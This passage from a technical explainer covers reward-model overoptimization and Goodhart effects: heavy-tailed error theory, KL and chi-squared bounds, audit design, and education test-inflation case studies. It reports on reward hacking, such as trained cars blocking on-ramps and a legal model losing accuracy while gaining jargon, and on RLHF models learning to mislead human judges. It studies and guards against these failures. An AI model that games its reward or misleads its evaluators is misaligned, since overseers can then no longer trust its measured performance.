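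If errors follow a bell curve, fewer than one item in a billion has an error above 6 standard deviations. But many real quantities, such as financial returns, have *heavy tails*, which means that the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows.

Keep the standard bell curve for the goal, but let errors be positive or negative with equal probability, and let the chance of an error above *x* be

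$$P(\text{error} > x) = \frac{1}{2x^2} \quad \text{for } x \geq 1$$

One item in 200 now has an error above 10. The table compares this case with the bell-curve case when a filter keeps the same share of items in both.

| Threshold on the measure | Share kept | Pressure (nats) | Average goal, heavy-tailed errors | Average goal, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
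| 3 | 9% | 2.5 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4% | 3.2 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5.3 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.005% | 9.9 | 0.02 | 2.9 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the filter helps most when it keeps roughly one item in eleven. Tightening it further makes the selection worse, until the kept items are no better than items picked at random.

If the goal and the error follow the same bell curve, the most likely way to score 10 is to get 5 from each, because two moderately extreme values together are far more common than a single value of 10. If the errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error is much more likely than any combination that involves a good item. A score above 10 then mostly reflects a large error, and because the errors are independent of the goal, it gives almost no information about the item.

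The negative correlation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found among top scorers arises because a bad item needs a bigger error to pass a high threshold, and heavy-tailed errors that pass a threshold tend to overshoot it in proportion to their size. From this they derive a rough rule that keeping a smaller share than $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$, where $r$ is the correlation, can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.90 that means keeping at least 49 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule needs errors with a finite variance, which the errors in the table do not have. It would also rule out almost every filter in use, and it is a poor guide outside the cases that motivated it. In another of their examples the goal has a heavy tail too, and the harm begins only when the filter keeps about one item in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier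 than the error's, very high scores become better evidence of quality the higher they are.

Exponential tails fall between the two extremes. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove what happens under best-of-*n* when the goal has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With bell-curve errors, the average goal value climbs to that limit. With exponential tails it rises to a plateau and stays there, and with heavier tails it eventually returns to the average of a random item. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the average fell with the heaviest tails but not with mildly heavy ones. The theory guarantees a decline in that case too, but it starts beyond 512 candidates. Best-of-*n* depends mainly on the top 1/*n* of the items, so a test with 500 candidates gives almost no evidence about best-of-50,000.

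### Why a KL penalty does not rescue the heavy-tailed case

When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, penalizing KL divergence to keep optimization from going too far does not guarantee a real gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case, however high the score and however small the KL limit, some policy reaches that score within that limit and is no better than the policy training started from.

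In the table, one item in two million has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. If a policy produces such an item once in 200 outputs and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by 10, a very large gain, while its average goal value hardly changes. The KL divergence is only 0.04 nats, about a fifth of that of best-of-2. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 20,000 outputs gains the same 10 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0006 nats. A rare event adds to KL divergence roughly in proportion to how often the new policy produces it, multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more frequent it has become. That logarithm grows much more slowly than the size of the errors.

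The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training under an ordinary penalty will increase both the reward and the divergence, and that the policy could still do better on the goal. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because the policy can then keep raising its score only by making its rare errors more extreme. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the penalty improves performance on the goal without limit.

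Kwa and colleagues examined which kind of tail real reward models have, using two small open ones built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot with the larger one. The scores looked close to a bell curve in two of the three tests. An outlier made the result ambiguous when the larger model scored random tokens, but chatbot text is the more relevant case.

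They also searched directly for sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own text. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that using it 1 percent of the time would take 13 nats of optimization, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million samples. This would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, so the trick the theorem describes would have failed badly here.

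This is decent evidence against a KL catastrophe in those two models but weak evidence about others. Kwa and colleagues infer the tails of errors from the tails of scores, and 16,000 samples are too few to show what happens once in a million. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also estimates the tail from scores alone, separately for each prompt. This saves the cost of human labels, but a prompt with many very high scores may be one that the model answers well.

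### When bad items have larger errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that answers eventually got worse as they were optimized harder against a reward model. If reward-model errors have light tails, errors that are independent of answer quality cannot explain this decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were related to quality, so that whatever earned an answer an undeserved score also made it worse.

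Such a relation can do harm even when every distribution is a bell curve. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers answers that are either correct or wrong. Correct answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The first few extra draws help, because the higher average matters most. Later the wider spread matters more, and the top score tends to belong to a wrong answer. The crossover comes at about

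$$n^\star = e^{\frac{1}{2}(a/b)^2}$$

where *a* is the lead of correct answers in average score and *b* is the amount by which the standard deviation of wrong answers exceeds that of correct ones. Suppose correct answers lead by one point on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover is at about 3,000 draws. If theirs is 1.5, it is at about 7. The formula is only approximate, but it shows how much depends on a difference in spread that no measure of overall accuracy reveals. Gui and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the worst items had the largest bell-curve errors. Best-of-*n* ended up below random selection, and one of the measures that failed still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

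Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort what can happen at the limit of optimization into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation among the top items | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below some level short of its maximum |
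| Strong | not specified | falls to its minimum |

Two independent bell curves give the benign outcome, and the heavy-tailed errors in the table above give the weak one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi then drop the assumption of independence. If goal and error follow a joint bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them. A positive correlation makes the gain smaller relative to the score, and a negative one makes it larger. Within this family, the goal falls only if the measure and the goal are negatively correlated, which a check of ordinary items would reveal. The joint bell curve can therefore give false reassurance, because it excludes cases where the goal falls even though such a check finds no problem.

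Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The goal is never negative and averages 1. As the threshold on the measure rises, the average goal of the selected items falls to zero, its minimum, so this is the strong outcome. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an item must then be even lower on the goal to have an equally large error. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², items that score above 100 on the measure average about 0.0001 on the goal. If it falls as 1/*x*⁴, they average about 0.00000001.

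The two cases differ at the same threshold because the filter is far stricter with the lighter tail. A threshold of 100 lets through one item in a hundred million with the lighter tail and one in ten thousand with the heavier one. When both filters keep the same, sufficiently small share of items, the average goal in both cases equals that share. The selection fails because the worst items have the largest errors. The weight of the tail only determines which score corresponds to a given strictness.

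Gui and colleagues put all of these cases into one formula. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average goal of items at rank *u*. The average goal under best-of-*n* is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Only the order of the scores matters. If *Q* never falls as the rank rises, *V* never falls as *n* rises, so best-of-*n* can decline only if the items near the top are worse than those a little below them. At *n* = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of ranks. A developer who can check whether each answer in a pool is correct can estimate *Q* and use it to calculate the real gain for every *n* up to the size of the pool, without assuming anything about tails.

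When they did this for public data on five tasks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, declines were rare and occurred only in programming. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one reward model improved the selection without a clear decline when it was given both the question and the answer. When the researchers gave it only the answer, the share of correct selections peaked at *n* = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by *n* = 256, and the answers it ranked in the top 1 percent were worse than the average answer.

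### A guarantee that does not depend on the tail

Everything so far has required knowledge of the largest errors. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a minimum for the true gain from only the correlation on ordinary items and how far optimization has moved.

"Correlated Proxies" calls a measure an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the goal is *r*, greater than zero, on the behaviour of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the measure does worse on the goal than the base policy. This is a stricter condition than overoptimization, in which performance on the goal falls from its peak but may remain above where it started. The paper tests the definition in five settings, including simulated traffic, insulin dosing and the training of a chatbot. In all five, the measure was correlated with the goal under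 the base policy, and unrestrained optimization left performance on the goal below its starting point. In the traffic simulation, the measure was average speed and the goal was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing freely, and the true reward, which is minus the total commuting time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,000.

The distance in their bound is not KL divergence but the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². For each item, take the relative change in its probability, square it, and average over the original distribution:

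$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

where *p* is an item's original probability and *q* its probability after optimization. A filter that keeps the top half doubles the probability of half the items, a relative change of +1, and removes the others, a change of −1, so χ² is 1. In general a filter that keeps the top share *k* has a χ² of 1/*k* − 1.

Because of the squaring, chi-squared divergence rises sharply when rare items become much more common. The two policies that gained 10 points from rare errors had KL divergences of 0.04 and 0.0006 nats, but both had a χ² of about 50. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a related result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). For a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in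 the table, limiting such a divergence limits how far the score can rise, while limiting KL divergence does not. A limit on the score does not show whether the goal has gone up.

To derive Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, express both measure and goal in standard deviations from their averages on the original distribution. Write *m* for the measured gain and *g* for the true gain, and consider the quantity

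$$d = \text{measure} - r \times \text{goal}$$

On the original distribution *d* averages zero. Its variance there is 1 + *r*² − 2*r*², which is 1 − *r*². After optimization its average is *m* − *rg*. This average has changed only because some items have become more probable and others less, so it equals the average, over the original distribution, of *d* times the relative change in probability. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Here those are $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

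$$m - rg \leq \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

and rearranging gives

$$g \geq \frac{m - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

With *r* = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a measured gain of 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.8 − 0.436)/0.9, or about 0.40. Keeping the top half of the items gives these values of χ² and measured gain when scores follow a bell curve. If the goal and the errors also followed bell curves, the true gain would be 0.72. The lower bound is smaller because it assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

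Part of that price is avoidable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumptions and prove that, in the same standardized units,

$$g \geq r m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Some of the shift in probabilities must have gone into raising the measure, so only the rest can cause hidden harm. Accounting for this raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.40 to about 0.46.

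Both guarantees fall quickly as the pressure rises, and they reach zero at the same point. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.90, that happens when a filter keeps a little under 4 percent of the items, or when someone picks the best of slightly more than 50. At a correlation of 0.71 it happens when the filter keeps about 21 percent, and at 0.99 when it keeps about 0.2 percent. The company's filter kept 1 percent at a correlation near 0.9, which was much too strict for any gain to be guaranteed.

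A negative result does not predict harm, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the measure and the goal even though no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero.

### Which inputs someone can estimate

The *measured gain* is the easy part to calculate, because it requires only the scores of a sample of items before and after optimization and the standard deviation of the scores before optimization.

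When the optimization is a hard filter, *chi-squared divergence* can be calculated directly from the share kept. For best-of-*n*, it is at most (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1), by the same reasoning about ranks that produced the KL formula. For a trained chatbot, developers can compute the probability of any answer before and after training, but a few answers whose probability has risen enormously dominate the average, so a sample that misses them may give much too low a figure. The divergence is harder still to estimate for agents that act over many steps. It has to cover all the situations the agent reaches, because slightly smaller insulin doses can add up to a very different course of blood sugar. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell the old behaviour from the new.

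Checking the KL divergence first often makes this work unnecessary, because χ² is never less than $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$. A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from its starting point therefore has a χ² of at least 22,000. At a correlation of 0.90, its measured gain would have to exceed 65 standard deviations before any true gain was guaranteed. The bound is useful for mild filters, small *n*, or training that stays very close to its starting point, but after heavy training it almost never guarantees a true gain.

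The *correlation* takes the most work to estimate, because it requires measuring the goal itself on a random sample of original items. If measure and goal are roughly bell-shaped and 200 careful ratings show a correlation of 0.90, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.87 to 0.92, which puts the guaranteed gain in the example between about 0.35 and 0.45. The quality of the ratings matters more than their number. Random mistakes by the raters make the correlation look lower than it is, so the estimate is conservative. But if an encyclopedic tone raises the raters' scores as well as the classifier's, the correlation comes out too high, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not correct it.

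The *tail of the errors* is mostly impossible to estimate before optimization, because a random sample contains hardly any top-scoring items. Rating such items directly is far more informative, so a limited budget for careful judgement should be spent on them.

All these estimates also assume that optimization only changes how common existing items are. If publishers write new pages to suit the filter, some pages have an original probability of zero, so χ² is infinite and no gain is guaranteed, however high the correlation was.

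## Checking against a measure that was not optimized

An estimate made before optimization cannot cover pages that publishers have not yet written or answers that only a trained policy would give. Someone has to judge them afterward with a second measure of the same goal. This *audit measure* can be slow and expensive because it only has to score a sample.

### How to run an audit

1. Choose an audit measure whose weaknesses differ from those of the first measure. If the company suspects that its classifier rewards an encyclopedic tone, it can pay specialists to check the facts on each page. A second classifier trained on the same readers' ratings would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.
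2. Keep the audit measure out of every training and selection decision. Nobody should use it to tune the classifier or to choose between versions of the filter.
3. Draw the sample from the optimized items. For a filter, these are the pages that pass. For a trained chatbot, they are new answers from the trained model.
4. Score the sample on both measures at several levels of pressure, including none. The levels can be different cut-offs, different values of *n*, or copies of a model saved at different points in training.
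5. Plot both averages against the pressure, each in standard deviations of the original items.

The company's million pages, with their 2,000 imitation encyclopedia articles, would give the following points if the specialists judged quality perfectly.

| Share kept | Pressure (nats) | Average score | Average quality | Share of the gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 88% |
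| 10% | 2.3 | 1.81 | 1.54 | 85% |
| 2% | 3.9 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 72% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.99 | 1.77 | 59% |
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 3.43 | 1.25 | 36% |
| 0.2% | 6.2 | 4.00 | −0.92 | none |

If the company audited only the top 1 percent, it would find pages far better than the ordinary web and would never learn that a looser filter picks better ones. The share carried over, in the last column, also gives an earlier warning than quality does. Under the bell-curve rule, it would stay at 88 percent, the correlation on ordinary pages, at every cut-off. At the 2 percent cut-off, it has already dropped to 72 percent, although quality is at its peak.

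Averages are safer to plot than pass rates. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that comparisons between school tests often depend on where the pass mark lies. Suppose every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations on two tests. If 50 percent used to pass the first test, its pass rate rises to 58 percent. If only 7 percent used to pass the second, its pass rate rises to about 10 percent. The gain on the second test looks less than half as large, though the pupils improved equally on both.

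### Kentucky's two tests

Education researchers have run audits like this for decades. In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS, and schools could earn cash rewards or come under state supervision depending on their results. The test relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, which reformers often hope will be harder to drill for than multiple choice.

The audit measure was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. It gives no results for individual schools, so a school gains nothing by preparing for it. Researchers compared how much Kentucky's average changed on each test, in standard deviations, for the same grade and roughly the same years.

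Koretz reports in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015) that two years into the programme, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. A real gain of that size would lift an average pupil to about the 77th percentile of the earlier distribution. After three years, about a quarter of the state-test gain in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics had carried over to NAEP.

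In 1995 a panel of five testing experts, including Daniel Koretz, advised the state legislature that the test was "seriously flawed" and too unreliable for deciding which schools to reward or penalize (Harp, 1995).

### Whether the tests simply covered different things

Such a gap could arise from a real gain if Kentucky's teachers had improved at teaching things that the state valued and NAEP omitted. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept that even meaningful gains carry over only partly to another test, because no two tests support quite the same conclusions. They infer that comparing two tests is useful only when the gap is very large.

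In Kentucky the gap between gains on the state test and gains on NAEP was very large. Differing content is a weak explanation, because the legislature had required the state test to follow NAEP's own frameworks, the documents that set out what NAEP covers. Teachers' responses also point to score inflation. Those surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

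Other studies avoid the problem by keeping the content the same. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes students who practised material in one order and were then tested on it in reverse. They scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower than students tested in the practised order.

Inflation is therefore a much better explanation than differing content for the gap in Kentucky's reading scores. In mathematics, differing content could account for part of the gap, so the real share may be more than a quarter.

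Koretz traces score inflation to tests sampling only a small part of a subject, and much the same part each year. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered 58 percent of the state's standards. Teachers can respond by *reallocation*, spending more time on what the test usually covers and less on the rest. Pupils improve at the tested parts, but their scores overstate how well they know the whole subject. Teachers can also respond by *coaching*, which exploits incidental features of the questions. In New York, four of five questions on scientific notation asked pupils to pick the largest of four numbers written with the same base. A pupil could answer by picking the number with the largest raised digit, without knowing what an exponent is.

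To detect reallocation, an audit must cover parts of the subject that the first test neglects. To detect coaching, it can cover the same material but has to ask about it in unfamiliar ways, as researchers do when they write new questions for an old AI benchmark.

An audit also needs a comparison group, because a gain that the whole country shared is weak evidence that one state's programme worked. In Texas, scores on the state test rose sharply during the 1990s. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that one team at RAND, a research institute, celebrated the state's gains on NAEP, while another found them small and similar to those nationwide.

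### How large the gap usually is

Kentucky is an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the United States from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the change that spanned the pandemic. Over two years, results on state tests rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than results on NAEP. That is small beside Kentucky's three-quarters of a standard deviation, but the average rise on state tests was only 0.046 and NAEP results fell by 0.005, so on average none of the gain carried over to NAEP.

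The ranking of states by improvement was much more reliable. After allowing for errors in both tests, reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between a state's change on its own test and its change on NAEP. The state tests therefore provided a good deal of information about which states had improved most, even though the size of the average gain was misleading. The study does not settle whether the gap comes from inflation or from state tests matching what schools teach more closely than NAEP does.

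It also shows how noisy an audit can be. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, yet real differences account for less than half of the variation between states in its two-year changes. The typical error in a state's NAEP change is 0.045 standard deviations. Combining the NAEP change with the state test, after correcting for the average gap and discounting the part that does not predict NAEP, reduces the error to 0.028. A measure under pressure can therefore still add information if an audit has shown how far to discount it.

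### How many items to check

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 percent of questions correctly before training, and its developers want to know whether training has reduced that to 75 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. The number of answers they need to check from each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

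where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for those two requirements, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. With 0.80 and 0.75 this comes to about 1,090 answers from each version. A 10-point fall would need only about 290.

Asking both versions of the model the same questions greatly reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If training turns 7.5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and 2.5 percent from wrong to right, about 310 questions are enough to detect the net drop of 5 percentage points. This pairing isn't possible for a data filter, which keeps or discards pages without changing them.

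Even a large sample can miss a failure confined to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose accuracy has dropped from 80 to 30 percent among the 2 percent of answers with the highest rewards, and has not changed elsewhere. The overall average falls by only one point, and the developers would need more than 25,000 answers from each version to detect that drop. If they sampled the top 2 percent directly, twenty answers would usually be enough, because about six would be correct instead of the expected sixteen.

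The one-point fall matters because further optimization favors the highest-scoring answers. If the developers used best-of-50 with the same reward model, about 64 percent of the winning answers would come from the top 2 percent, and overall accuracy would drop to about 48 percent. They should therefore spread the audit across score bands and check the highest band most heavily.

### When the audit shares the measure's errors

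An audit measure is useful only to the extent that it does not share the first measure's errors. If a score rises by 1.0, of which 0.2 is real and 0.8 is error, an audit that shares none of the error would show a gain of 0.2. An audit that shares half of it would show 0.6, and the developers would conclude that most of the gain was real.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. The paper also tracked accuracy and a score for how expert an answer looks, neither of which affected training. On 320 separate questions, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.07, while the score for looking expert rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

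That second score is a poor check on quality because it combines the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depends almost entirely on length. Anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the model had improved. No human judges took part, so the experiment does not show that the answers would have misled people.

The whole fall in accuracy came from responses that lacked the required final line giving an answer. The share that included it dropped from 90 to 11 percent. Training had lengthened the responses until they reached a limit of 256 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the last line. Of the roughly 35 responses that still gave an answer, 66 percent were right, compared with 56 percent before training, but 35 responses are too few to establish that the model kept its legal ability. The low accuracy correctly showed that the model had become nearly useless as trained,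 but someone had to read the responses to find out why.

Repeated audits would have caught the problem early. Less than a tenth of the way through training, accuracy on a set of 84 questions had fallen from 0.50 to 0.44 and then to 0.33, while the reward was rising. The first drop was five questions and could easily be chance, but after the second the model was answering fourteen fewer questions correctly than at the start.

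An audit can work well when it uses a different kind of evidence from the optimized measure. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's task was to find defects, and its precision in doing so had not changed.

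### When people start to act on the audit

An audit measure also loses its independence if people use it to choose what to keep. Suppose developers have twenty versions of a model, each exactly 80 percent accurate, and audit each one on its own sample of 1,000 answers. Chance alone will make the highest-scoring version look about 82.4 percent accurate. If they pick that version and report that figure, they have optimized against the audit.

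Some decisions have to depend on the audit, since an audit that could never change a decision would be pointless. Abandoning a training run after accuracy has collapsed does little damage to the audit, because that decision depends on a difference much larger than the noise. Choosing week after week among candidates with similar scores does much more damage. Developers who need to do that should choose using one sample and take the final figure from a second, unused sample.

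People can also affect an audit by changing which items it includes. Kentucky's reading results on NAEP eventually rose between 1994 and 1998, but some pupils with disabilities were excluded from the 1998 test, which put the gain in doubt. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

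### When optimized answers mislead the judges

Training a chatbot on human preferences can make its wrong answers harder to recognize, which can also make careful human judgement a less reliable audit. The best-known evidence comes from models much weaker than current ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

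A 24-point increase in the percentage of wrong answers that judges accept can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges accept 90 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so they approve 65 percent of all answers. If training leaves accuracy unchanged but judges now accept 64 percent of the wrong answers, approval rises to 77 percent.

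Correcting for the judges' mistakes using their old error rates does not help. In this example it would give an accuracy of 74 percent, when the true figure is still 50. The developers need to measure the judges' error rates again on the trained model's answers, using questions whose correct answers they know. If no such questions exist, they can give some judges much more time or better tools and see whether the verdicts change. The time limit also matters for interpreting the 2024 result, because the judges' working conditions were closer to those of hurried annotators than to those of an expert with a day to spend on each answer.

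## Reward models: how true quality rises and falls during optimization

Measuring how the quality of a model's answers changes from no optimization to far too much, for reward models of different sizes, would take more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by using a second, larger reward model in place of human judges. Most later work on overoptimization starts from their experiment.

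### A reward model in place of people

The larger model, the *gold reward model*, had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its score as the goal. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The researchers marked the answer with the higher gold score in each of 100,000 pairs and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and used these models' scores as the measure. They then optimized the policy against the smaller models, using best-of-*n* (for *n* up to 60,000) and reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores along the way.

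Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. One prompt was a riddle asking what can be full of holes and still hold water. Among ten answers, a reward model with 12 million parameters gave the highest score to the correct one, a sponge, but among a hundred it gave the highest score to a sentence about a tornado. The top-scoring answer's reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

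### Two curves and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *R* the gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The researchers found that these formulas fit their results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* is how fast true quality improves at first, and *b* is how strongly the curve bends down.

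The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{a}{2b}$$

and the gain there is *a*²/4*b*. For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and the gain there is *b* times *d*.

The researchers did not derive these formulas from a theory; they tried several and kept the ones that fit. The best-of-*n* formula has stronger support because they chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 candidates well. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

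With the invented constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, true quality under best-of-*n* sampling peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an *n* of about 1,400.

| Candidates (*n*) | KL (nats) | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
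| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 0 |

Best-of-16 already gets about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. Sampling past the peak mostly wastes compute, since the policy loses only 7 percent of the gain with forty times the optimal number of candidates. Reinforcement learning overshoots more easily. Without a penalty, its KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew steadily with training time, and a run that nobody stops will go well past its peak.

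The *n* at which quality peaks is also hard to forecast. If a slightly better reward model lowered *b* from 0.20 to 0.18, the best *n* would rise from 1,400 to about 6,100, but the gain at the peak would rise only from 1.25 to 1.39. A forecast of the peak gain can therefore be fairly good even when the forecast of the best *n* is off by a factor of four.

### Larger reward models, more data, larger policies

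True quality peaked higher with larger reward models. For both methods, *b* fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from the fall in *b*. The position of the peak in reinforcement learning depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, so a small decrease in *b* can move it a long way. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.40 to 0.36 moves the peak from 20 nats to 35.

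More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, while training on the same 2,000 four times did not. The constants varied less regularly with data size than with model size, and the paper gives no formula for how they depend on data size.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between measure and goal. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence for a general rule.

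*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) did find an effect of policy size, in methods that train the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality also rose and then fell with these methods. A policy with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, and one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. The two results may not conflict, because the policy in these methods is also the reward model, so both grow together. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher gold scores.

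### Why noise alone does not produce the fall

If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the gold score would lag behind the measure but never fall. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds if the errors instead all stay within a narrow range.

Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality can undo the gains from selection, but they can't push average quality below where it started. A good answer is still at least as likely as a bad one to reach any given score, so picking by score cannot favour bad answers on average. If selection does lower average quality, the errors must be related to quality.

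The measure rose roughly in proportion to *d*. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and *a* to noise. They attribute the bending, *b*, mostly to extremal failure, a more serious problem in which optimization moves the answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. If they are right, larger reward models have a smaller *b* because they stay more accurate on unfamiliar answers. This is an interpretation of fitted constants, and the experiment did not test it separately.

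Length is a plausible example of how this happens. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs of summaries in which a person had edited one to improve it. When the edit made the summary shorter, human evaluators still preferred the improved version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. Such a bias does little harm among ordinary summaries, but optimization can make much longer answers typical. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which compared simulated feedback with human feedback, best-of-16 doubled the average answer from 278 to 570 characters. Some of that was probably a real gain, since the human annotators also liked longer answers. The bias becomes harmful once answers are longer than readers want and the reward model still gives longer ones higher scores.

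### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

The missing formula for data came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true quality anyone can gain from *M* comparisons if the policy may move at most *K* nats. Their answer is that the gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

so that whichever of the two is scarcer sets the limit.

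In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to any given prompt with probability *p*. The gain is then at most

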